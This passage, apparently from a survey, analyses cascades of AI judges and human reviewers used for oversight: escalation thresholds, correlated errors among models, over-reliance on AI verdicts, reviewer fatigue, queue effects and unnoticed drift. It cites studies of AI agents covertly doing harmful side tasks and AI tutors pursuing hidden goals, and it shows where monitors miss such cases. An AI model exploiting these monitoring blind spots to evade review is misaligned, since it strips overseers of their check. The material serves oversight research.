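The cascade with an uncalibrated threshold never reached the target. Mistral-7B evaluated every pair first and, because it was overconfident, made 60% of the decisions, compared with 28% under the tested thresholds. The fourth method used the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 Turbo's observed error rate on the calibration set was below 10%, with no allowance for sampling error. It failed in more than half the runs. The tested cascade was designed to fail in at most 10% of runs, and it succeeded in 90.8%.

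In exchange, the cascade gave no verdict on 44% of the pairs. In a similar experiment with chatbot answers and a target of 85%, it decided 63% of the pairs and reached the target in 91% of runs. Some of the undecided pairs there were matters of taste, and more review would probably not settle many of them. On average, 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority's answer on the undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the decided pairs.

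Prompting each judge five times is also expensive. Jung and colleagues report a saving of about 40% compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but in that comparison they prompted GPT-4 Turbo five times as well. The five-prompt cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once. A one-prompt version cost 0.66 times as much and decided nearly as many pairs (60.9%). When they lowered the target to 80%, which GPT-4 Turbo alone usually missed, the one-prompt cascade cost 0.22 times as much and decided 77.6% of the pairs.

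### A cheap judge in front of GPT-6

Li and colleagues tested whether a cascade could keep the accuracy of a much more expensive reviewer without leaving any case undecided. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If its confidence was below the threshold, GPT-6 judged the pair without access to JEV's verdict, and its decision was final.

They set the threshold at 0.9, the lowest value at which the cascade's accuracy on 96 labelled pairs was no more than two points below GPT-6's. They chose this rule before looking at any results on the 1,610 test pairs.

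| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of JEV's errors escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 82% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 90% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 85% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.93 points more accurate than GPT-6 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.66) at 41% of its fee. The whole gain came from RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. On the harder problems of JudgeBench, the cascade was slightly less accurate than GPT-6, though the difference could be due to chance, and it saved only a third of the fee.

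By a rough count from the percentages, JEV alone would have made about 147 errors and GPT-6 alone about 121. The cascade made about 106, of which 22 were JEV errors that it accepted and about 84 were GPT-6 errors on the escalated pairs. The cascade did better than GPT-6 alone because JEV made fewer errors than GPT-6 on the 1,103 accepted pairs (22 versus 37). GPT-6 made or repeated about four-fifths of the cascade's errors.

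JEV's confidence helped somewhat in choosing which cases to escalate. On a larger collection of 4,850 cases, a cascade with the same threshold was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the same budget was spent escalating cases at random. After seeing the results, Li and colleagues also tested seven other inexpensive models as the first judge, with GPT-6 as the second. With GPT-4.1 mini, the cascade accepted the first judge's verdict on only 8% of the JudgeBench pairs and cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. The cascades with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B accepted far more verdicts but lost 4.4 and 7.4 points on JudgeBench. An inexpensive first judge is therefore of little use if its confidence rarely reaches the threshold or is high on cases it gets wrong.

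Li and colleagues first simulated the cascade from verdicts they had collected separately, and later ran it live on 570 pairs from two new sources. In 400 of these, a model had given one right and one wrong answer to the same problem in mathematics, science, coding or instruction following. The other 170 were JudgeBench pairs written by a different model. They chose material on which JEV is weak, to check that the cascade would escalate enough. They set a separate threshold for each source on 100 labelled pairs, using a stricter rule to allow for the small sample.

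The thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the test pairs, while GPT-6 alone and the cascade were each right on 90.2%. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, including 93% of JEV's errors, and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6. It saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair compared with 1.91 for GPT-6. In an earlier live run on the old benchmarks, where fewer than half the pairs needed escalation, the median dropped from 2.10 seconds to 0.27.

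So the procedure protected accuracy when the judge was weak, but most of the saving disappeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast models that return decisions without written reasoning, describes a more extreme example. The first judge performed close to chance, and the cascade had to escalate 92.3% to 100% of cases to meet a standard its designers had set in advance.

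### Reviewers that repeat the error

Rao and Callison-Burch got a much less encouraging result on accuracy. They used nine datasets containing 5,003 judgments with human labels, each rating one piece of work on one criterion. The datasets for chemistry answers and health advice had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven had ordered levels. The weak judges were JEV and Perplexity's Decider. The reviewers were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are among their makers' cheaper models but still cost 16 to 357 times as much as the weak judges.

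Three reviewers each judged JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with ordered levels, 84 in all. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. On the Decider's most confident errors, 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%) repeated the Decider's wrong answer.

Some repetition would occur even if the errors were independent. Suppose people put an essay's grammar at level 4 and JEV puts it at level 3. If Gemini gives level 3 to 60% of the other essays that people put at level 4, it has a 60% chance of repeating JEV's error by chance alone. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated this rate for every case and reviewer, and it averaged 50.3% for JEV's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's. This baseline already accounts for judges that are all too harsh in general, so the repetition above this baseline comes from judges making the same mistake about particular pieces of work.

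Disagreements among the human raters may account for many of these repeats, but the reviewers also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. More thinking didn't help, as 97.2% of the reviewers' verdicts repeated JEV's errors at high reasoning effort. With a more expensive model from each of the same three companies, the figure was 94.8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the verdicts they had collected to calculate how well cascades would have performed. They compared each cascade with the *best single judge*, the most accurate of the reviewers and the weak judge, including versions of the weak judge given the question in a different form. The table gives the results with JEV as the first judge. "Best threshold in hindsight" means they chose the threshold on the same cases they scored, which overstates the cascade's performance. For the next column, they chose the threshold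 on one half of the cases and scored the cascade on the other half.

| Material | Best single judge | Gain, best threshold in hindsight | Gain, threshold from the other half | Cost of matching the best reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −0.4 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Health advice | 79.6% | +2.0 | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| Learners' essays | 29.8% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| Single dialogue turns | 70.7% | −5.2 | −7.3 | 45.5% |
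| Whole dialogues | 59.7% | 0.0 | −0.9 | 77.9% |
| Assistant replies | 54.3% | +0.6 | −0.9 | 35.6% |
| Answers to lay questions | 71.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39.0% |
| Replies on set topics | 70.6% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 47.5% |
| Replies in character | 74.6% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31.3% |

With a threshold chosen in advance, the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. In the other set-ups with reviewers from the same price range, the largest gain was 2.7 points, with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Cascades with more expensive reviewers beat the best single judge from either price range by at most 1.7 points. Voting among the judges did no better.

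The last column is much more favourable. It shows the cost of a cascade that matches the best reviewer's accuracy, as a share of that reviewer's cost. The cascade saved more than half on seven of the nine sets. It saved least on the essays, where JEV's confidence did not predict its errors and the cascade had to escalate nearly everything. When the reviewers marked all the criteria for a piece of work in one request, which made them cheaper, the cascade saved more than half on only four sets.

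### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Li and colleagues compared the cascade with GPT-6 alone, while Rao and Callison-Burch compared it with the best single judge. Much of the apparent conflict between their results disappears when both are compared with the same baseline.

On all 1,500 RewardBench pairs, the JEV and GPT-6 cascade was right 93.8% of the time, 1.3 points better than GPT-6 alone. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single judge, was right 94.3% of the time. On the collection of 4,850 cases, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 reached 91.2%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 alone. Li and colleagues' cascades therefore gain almost nothing in accuracy when judged by Rao and Callison-Burch's method.

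The reverse happens with the Decider's cascade on the learners' essays. It was 17.4 points more accurate than its reviewer, which would look like a large gain in the first kind of comparison, but the reviewer was worse than the weak judge at marking essays. The cascade was also 3.7 points less accurate than the best single judge, which was the Decider itself with the question in another form.

The right comparison depends on the operator's position. An operator who already pays for GPT-6 wants to know how much a cheap first judge would save and whether it would do harm. If they are choosing a system from scratch, they should compare the cascade with each available model on its own. This comparison can be a little unfair to the cascade, because nobody knows which model is best until they have labelled test cases.

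The tasks also differ. In a JudgeBench pair, one answer is correct, and a judge can find it by working through the problem. GPT-6 corrected most of JEV's errors there. In 69 cases where the two disagreed, a person who didn't know which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 in 57 and with JEV in one. The label for a learner's essay, by contrast, is the average of two people's opinions. It may depend on conventions that the written criteria leave out, and a stronger model can't work those out by reasoning. The human raters put 36% of the essay judgments at the top two levels, while JEV and its three reviewers each put at most 4.2% there.

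The reviewer's strength probably matters too. GPT-6 is much better than JEV at mathematics, code and logic, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch's reviewers were often no more accurate than JEV. Their more expensive reviewers still repeated most of JEV's confident errors, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but they didn't test the companies' most capable models.

### Shared errors across models

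Models from different companies made many of the same mistakes well before these cascades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

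This makes a model judge too lenient towards models that share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer contained the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

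(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for perfect agreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

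They also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored ten points higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form. In a cascade, the supervised model, the weak judge and the reviewer might all make the same mistake. The weak judge would then be likely to approve the answer with confidence, and the reviewer would offer no protection.

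Newer leading models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases, averaged 0.42 among leading models from different companies. But it averaged only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

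The correlation shows how often a reviewer would repeat the weak judge's errors. If the judge errs on a share j of cases, the reviewer on a share r, and the correlation is ρ, the reviewer's error rate on the judge's errors is

r + ρ × √(r(1 − r)(1 − j)/j).

Suppose the judge and the reviewer are both leading models with an error rate of 8%. With ρ = 0.42, the reviewer repeats 0.08 + 0.42 × 0.92 = 47% of the judge's errors. Now suppose the judge is a small model that errs on 34% of cases, about the average for the small models in this experiment. With ρ = 0.07, the reviewer repeats 11% of the judge's errors. A large gap in ability makes the reviewer much more useful for each error it reviews, but a judge that errs on a third of cases will probably have to escalate many of them.

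JEV and GPT-6 lie between these two examples. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors (20%), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. On RewardBench, the published counts imply that it repeated about half, with a correlation of about 0.44. These two models seem to share more errors on ordinary comparisons of answers than on hard problems with a definite solution, which fits the results on rubrics.

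Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A unanimous verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of cases, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%.

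Based on these findings, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends that anyone planning a cascade measure the first judge's accuracy, since a cascade won't help if it is below 60%, and the correlation between the two models' errors, since there is little to gain if it is above 80%. The accuracy limit is too simple, because the value of escalating depends on how the judge compares with the reviewer on the cases in question. The Decider matched the levels that people gave on only 47% of the essay judgments, but escalation would have wasted money because no reviewer matched more than 30%.

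### Two ways for an error to survive

A weak judge's error can get through because the judge is confident and the reviewer never sees the case, or because the reviewer sees it and makes the same mistake. Raising the confidence threshold for escalation sends more of the confident errors to review, but corrects only those that the reviewer wouldn't repeat.

This makes JEV's confident errors matter less. In Li and colleagues' data, JEV made about 51 errors with a confidence of exactly 1, and no usable threshold would have escalated them. But GPT-6 and JEV were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 verdicts at that confidence, so GPT-6 would have corrected at most two of the errors. Many of the 51 may not have been errors at all, given the wrong labels described in the previous section.

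The same is true, though less strictly, of all cases above the 0.9 threshold. JEV was right on 94.7% of them and GPT-6 on 94.4%. Sending them all to GPT-6 would have cost a lot and made the system slightly less accurate.

Confident errors matter more when the reviewer would have corrected them. Li and colleagues also tested pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. JEV was right on 76.6% of these judgments and GPT-6 on 90.1%. On these pairs, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 was one percentage point less accurate than GPT-6 alone, because JEV confidently chose some wrong answers that GPT-6 would have rejected.

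Judge A, from the first section, made 200 confident errors in 7,500 accepted verdicts. The table shows what the operator would gain by having a stronger model review all 7,500, assuming an error costs 100, a review costs 2, and the reviewer never overturns a correct verdict.

| Share of confident errors the reviewer repeats | Errors corrected | Loss avoided | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
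| 20% | 160 | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 96% | 8 | 800 | 15,000 |

The first two shares are close to the rates at which GPT-6 repeated JEV's errors on JudgeBench and RewardBench. Those rates cover all of JEV's errors, and the rates for confident errors could well be higher, because repetition was most common in JEV's highest confidence band in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. The third share is the repetition rate for JEV's most confident errors on rubrics. At that rate, reviewing every accepted verdict is a waste of money, even though 200 wrong verdicts remain.

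Those errors do as much harm as any others. An operator who checks accepted verdicts with the same reviewer would find 8 errors among the 7,500 and conclude that the weak judge is almost never wrong when it is confident. The operator would need a reviewer that makes different mistakes to find the other 192.

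## Experiments with people as reviewers

Sending a judge's least confident verdicts to people improved accuracy in a large fact-checking experiment, but made almost no difference in another that covered a wider range of tasks. The reviewers in both experiments were paid online workers, not specialists. Newer research on tired or overloaded reviewers mostly simulates them.

### A gain on fact-checking

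Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It searched the web and decided whether each of 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers was accurate. The majority view of three trained fact-checkers counted as the right answer for each sentence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and about five or six of them rated each sentence. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences.

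The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 and the AI's answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

We can work out from these percentages where the errors were:

| | Escalated (280) | Accepted (1,638) | All (1,918) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 111 | 125 | 236 |
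| People's errors | 80 | 292 | 372 |
| Errors of the combined system | 80 | 125 | 205 |

The AI's confidence was above 0.62 on about 125 of its 236 errors (53%), so those errors never reached a reviewer. Even perfect reviewers would have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%.

A higher threshold would not have helped with these reviewers. On the accepted sentences, their majority verdict was wrong more than twice as often as the AI's. They would no doubt have caught some of the 125 confident errors, but they would have introduced more than they removed. The combined system was more accurate than the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74.

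Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new cases. They later collected new ratings from a more practised group and kept the threshold at 0.62. The combined system then reached 90.3%, so a lucky threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same, so this was only a partial check.

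The reviews also took about 61 hours of work, because the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings (5.5 each) and the raters averaged 25 an hour. This removed a net 30 errors, or one for every two hours of work. Review raised the chance of a right verdict by 0.108, so by the cost rule derived earlier, it was worthwhile only if an error cost at least nine times as much as a group review. Bachar and colleagues assumed that in content moderation a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. At that ratio, the 280 reviews would have cost as much as 179 errors.

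### Almost no gain on a wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach with GPT-5 mini on 1,586 items from eight collections. The items included reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, questions requiring a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952.

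The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is four more items out of 952 than the AI alone. Three of the four came from the questions that require a web search, where people could look things up and the model apparently answered from memory. The other was a science question. The researchers estimated that an experiment of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

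People could have contributed much more, because on 8.9% of the items the AI was wrong and the majority of people was right. A perfect router would therefore have added almost nine points. The AI's confidence did not identify those items, since it was about as high on many of the AI's wrong answers as on its right ones. The routing rules left 93% to 99% of items to the AI.

Escalation achieved so little because people did no better than the AI on the items where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues took roughly the least confident tenth of each collection (a fifth of one), which gave 122 test items. The AI was right on 46 of them (37.7%) and the majority of people on 43 (35.2%). The reported share of items that at least one of the two got right implies that people corrected 19 of the AI's errors and got 22 items wrong that the AI had right. Individuals averaged 28.4%, so a single reviewer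 would have done worse than the majority. The difference between people and the AI was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that people are worse on such items, but it gives no reason to escalate them. The best estimate is that sending them all to people would lower accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The AI was more accurate than people overall in both experiments, by 7 points in the first and 19 in the second, but whether escalation helps depends on the difference among the escalated cases. On the fact-checking task, the AI's accuracy dropped sharply when it was unsure, while people's accuracy dropped much less. In the mixed collection, the questions the AI was unsure about tended to be hard for people too. Neither the AI nor the majority of people got any of the 11 items right where the AI was least confident on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, so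 escalating such questions uses reviewers' time without correcting any errors.

The question format probably contributed. A fact-checker chooses between two verdicts, so an AI at its least confident is right about half the time, and a reviewer with modest knowledge can do better. In the second experiment, many questions had several options or required a written answer. An AI that is right 30% of the time on such questions may still know far more than a reviewer who doesn't know how to approach them.

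The two AIs also produced their confidence differently. The fact-checker searched for evidence in each run, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, averaged over the runs that gave its most common answer, and corrected it using labelled items. They also tried agreement between runs and many other scores. On a mixed set of 191 items, the best error ranking was 0.81. Some of that may reflect differences between the collections in the set, because a score can rank errors well across a mixture just by being lower on the harder collections, and it may then be of little use for finding errors within any one of them.

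All of these scores failed on deception, which matters most for oversight. The AI judge was wrong on 71 of 306 transcripts from three collections, and the error ranking was about 0.50 for every score, no better than chance. In SHADE-Arena, the hardest collection, an AI agent carries out an ordinary office task and sometimes a harmful one on the side. The judge was usually highly confident on these transcripts but was right on only 59% of them. A judge that always answered "suspicious" would have done better, since 67% of them contained a successful harmful task.

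People did no better on SHADE-Arena overall, getting 42% of the test items right, but they made different mistakes. They and the AI disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, and because the question was yes or no, one of them was right each time. People tended to notice behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI noticed wrong amounts and other departures from the instructions. In another collection, where an AI tutor pursues a hidden goal, people caught attempts to extract an email address and the AI caught suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by the kind of threat, which is promising because it doesn't rely on the AI's confidence. However, they found these patterns by reading the errors afterwards, in small samples, and haven't tested such a router.

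Both experiments used lay reviewers and AIs much weaker than current models. Experts might do much better on graduate-level science. A stronger judge would make fewer errors for people to correct, but it might make them with more confidence.

### Reviewers who see the AI's verdict

A reviewer is more useful when they don't repeat the judge's mistake, so what they see before deciding matters. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI assistance against no assistance, with a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 escalated sentences for three of the ten conditions. The 45% figure is implied by the other numbers in its row.

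| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong, a pattern called *over-reliance*. They made the same mistake as the AI on about 38% of its errors without assistance and about 55% with its full output. Showing only the quotations helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong, perhaps because the AI had often found useful evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

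Escalation makes over-reliance a worse problem, because it selects the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable. The AI fact-checker was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on 40% of the escalated ones. Raters still over-relied on it after reading several warnings that it could mislead them, and despite a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Giving raters an argument for each verdict removed the over-reliance but also the benefit, and their accuracy was 64.9%. They may have ignored this assistance, which was twice as long as any other kind.

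In a larger experiment, several people rated each escalated sentence with the quotations in front of them, and their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. About 168 errors remained, and roughly three-quarters were confident errors that no one had reviewed.

Xu and colleagues also found over-reliance on the AI. They gave reviewers the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the 122 least confident items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Most of the gain came from items the AI answered correctly, where reviewers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, reviewers still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

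Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers does not help if the AI decides what to ask them. In another condition, GPT-5 mini broke each item into smaller questions, sent a reviewer the ones it was unsure about, and combined the answers. This worked well on some factual questions but gave the wrong result on all 17 deception transcripts in the sample. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model wrote ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour, so a reviewer could have answered them all correctly without learning of the deception.

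### Practice and fatigue

A reviewer's accuracy also changes over time. In the fact-checking experiments, unassisted individuals' average accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. In the last round, the quotations no longer helped, and raters were significantly less accurate when shown the AI's full output with its confidence than with no assistance. Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because many of the people who saw the quotations had probably taken part before. An operator who tests assistance on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

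Accuracy can also fall within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Among online workers who labeled images, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

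When a reviewer becomes less accurate, the system should escalate less. In the earlier example, where an error costs 100 and a review costs 2, the threshold is 0.93 for a reviewer who errs 5% of the time. If fatigue raises the error rate to 15%, the threshold falls to 0.83. Mou and colleagues trained a system to make this adjustment using a case's position in the session and whether the reviewer had been right on recent cases. They compared it with an ordinary learned rule that does not account for time.

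The researchers' main tests simulate the reviewer. On small photographs in ten classes, the simulated reviewer's accuracy over 50 images followed the record of one of three real workers. They then replayed the 200 answers each worker had given.

| Worker | Fixed rule, simulated | Adaptive rule, simulated | Gain with the worker's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
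| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The gains with real answers were statistically significant for the first two workers but not for the third. Most of the benefit came from learning when a worker's performance tends to decline during a session. Without information about recent mistakes, the system lost at most 0.36 points. An operator with good records might therefore get most of the gain from a timetable, although the timetable would fail if a reviewer had an unusually bad day.

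Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist who tires over a working week, and the adaptive rule again did better. They based the fatigue pattern on a real study but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a hospital would gain. Trials in medical screening are a better guide because they involve working radiologists.

Adapting to a reviewer's fatigue has two drawbacks for oversight. The system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it escalates to them, and only if someone later checks the answers. If it estimates that the reviewer is tired and stops escalating, it gets no data to show when they recover. Adapting also gives the AI more authority when human attention is weakest. That is the right choice if the AI's accuracy on those cases is known, but it removes a check if the AI is confidently wrong. Mou and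 colleagues recommend that experts keep the power to override the system.

### Queues

A reviewer can also have more cases than they can handle. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out the best escalation rule when cases wait in a queue. Their reviewer is simulated and never makes a mistake, so the results cover only the effects of limited reviewer time.

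In their experiments, one question arrives in each round and the reviewer finishes a case with probability 0.35. A wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. With no waiting, the system should accept an answer that has at least a 0.75 chance of being right. But every case in the queue takes an average of 1/0.35 = 2.9 rounds, which adds about 0.086 to the cost of escalating another. In the last round, when no more questions will arrive, their formulas give these thresholds:

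| Cases already waiting | Accept if the chance of being right is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.09 |

When seven cases are waiting, accepting an answer that is probably wrong does less harm than making the queue longer. So the accepted-error rate can rise in a busy period even if the judge, the reviewer and the questions stay the same. In the model, an answer can only be accepted or escalated. A monitor of a coding agent could also hold a command until someone is free, but the agent's work would stop in the meantime, so the operator has to decide how much delay to tolerate.

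Saketos and colleagues also studied how a system can learn the judge's accuracy at each confidence level while it runs. The system learns the right answer only for cases it escalates. If the judge happens to be right in the first few cases reviewed at some level, a system that relies on the average accuracy so far will start accepting everything at that level and get no more evidence. Their method avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews, so at first it escalates some cases even when the judge seems sure.

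Learning how often the judge is wrong at a given level of confidence was valuable when confidence was misleading. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, two small Qwen models each answered every question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A simple system treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right. Its excess loss over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, the simple system was competitive. The learning method doesn't identify which of the accepted answers are wrong.

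### Three tiers with a person at the top

An operator can save human time by putting a stronger model between the weak judge and the human reviewer. The two designs below replace the reviewer with the known correct answer, so neither tests real reviewers.

Fanconi and van der Schaar used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions. The system passed a question to the larger model when the smaller one's confidence was low, and to a simulated person when the confidence estimate was too uncertain. Each time it asked the person, it received the right answer and adjusted its thresholds. They set the penalty for asking the person at a tenth of the penalty for an error. Over 1,000 questions, the full system had a lower total penalty than either model paired with the person on three of four datasets. The result on the fourth, a set of US medical exam questions,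 was unclear.

The saving depended on which model checked the small model's answers. On easy school science questions, having the larger model check them gave 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing cost than switching to the larger model for everything. Checking costs less than answering because the larger model only reads the answer and replies yes or no. However, it didn't clearly save money on the two sets of medical questions, and having the small model check its own answers gave no clear benefit on any dataset.

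Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested stronger models on 500 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. They first paired a reasoning model with a person and used the length of the model's reasoning as a sign of doubt. Qwen3 235B was wrong on about 3% of the problems. Sending the 7.5% with the longest reasoning to the person lowered the error rate on the rest to below 1%. The same method lowered DeepSeek R1's error rate from about 6% to 4%, but it did not help OpenAI's o3, whose errors were not concentrated in its longest answers.

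They then put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of Qwen3. On its own, Llama got 31% of the problems wrong, but it took 12 seconds per problem, compared with 126 for Qwen3. Depending on its confidence, Llama answered the problem, passed it to Qwen3 or sent it straight to the person. The table gives the average accuracy on problems that did not go to the person, as the share that did ranged from 0% to 20%.

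| Problems that skip the reasoning model | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: time saved | DeepSeek R1: accuracy | DeepSeek R1: time saved | DeepSeek R1: cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – | 96% | – | – |
| 50% | 96% | 28% | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| 60% | 93% | 38% | 91% | 37% | 46% |
| 75% | 86% | 56% | 85% | 55% | 64% |

A drop from 99% to 96% means about four times as many errors among the answers that nobody checks. If half the problems skip Qwen3, the expected time saving by simple arithmetic is 40%, but the actual saving was 28%. The fast model handled the easy problems, so those that reached Qwen3 took it longer than average.

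Zellinger and Thomson assume that the person answers instantly and is never wrong. We can estimate how accurate a real person would have to be in the two-tier system with Qwen3. The model made about 14 errors on the 500 problems, and escalation left at most about four. The person received about 37 problems, and Qwen3 had already solved roughly 27 of them. Escalation therefore makes the system more accurate only if the person solves more than about 73% of the escalated problems, which were among the hardest in the collection.

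## Tests in which the inputs change after the threshold is set

A threshold that worked on the calibration set can fail in use without any visible sign. Judge A, from the first section, escalated 2,500 of 10,000 verdicts and accepted 7,500, of which 200 were wrong. Suppose that some months later, a tenth of the cases are of a new kind, perhaps commands for a tool that the supervised agent has only just begun to use. The judge is wrong on half of these, but its confidence stays high and it escalates only 10% of them. If errors are equally common among the new cases it accepts and those it escalates, the numbers change like this:

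| | Before | Familiar cases after | New cases after | All cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalated | 2,500 | 2,250 | 100 | 2,350 |
| Accepted | 7,500 | 6,750 | 900 | 7,650 |
| Accepted errors | 200 | 180 | 450 | 630 |
| Accepted-error rate | 2.7% | 2.7% | 50% | 8.2% |

Accepted errors have more than tripled, but the figures that the operator can see without labelling accepted cases don't look alarming. Escalations have dropped by 6%, which looks like a small improvement. The judge's average confidence is still 0.98. A perfect reviewer overturns 32.8% of the escalated verdicts, compared with 32.0% before the change. The reviewer overturns half of the escalated new cases, but these overturned verdicts are only 50 of 770 corrections, so somebody would have to count them separately to notice.

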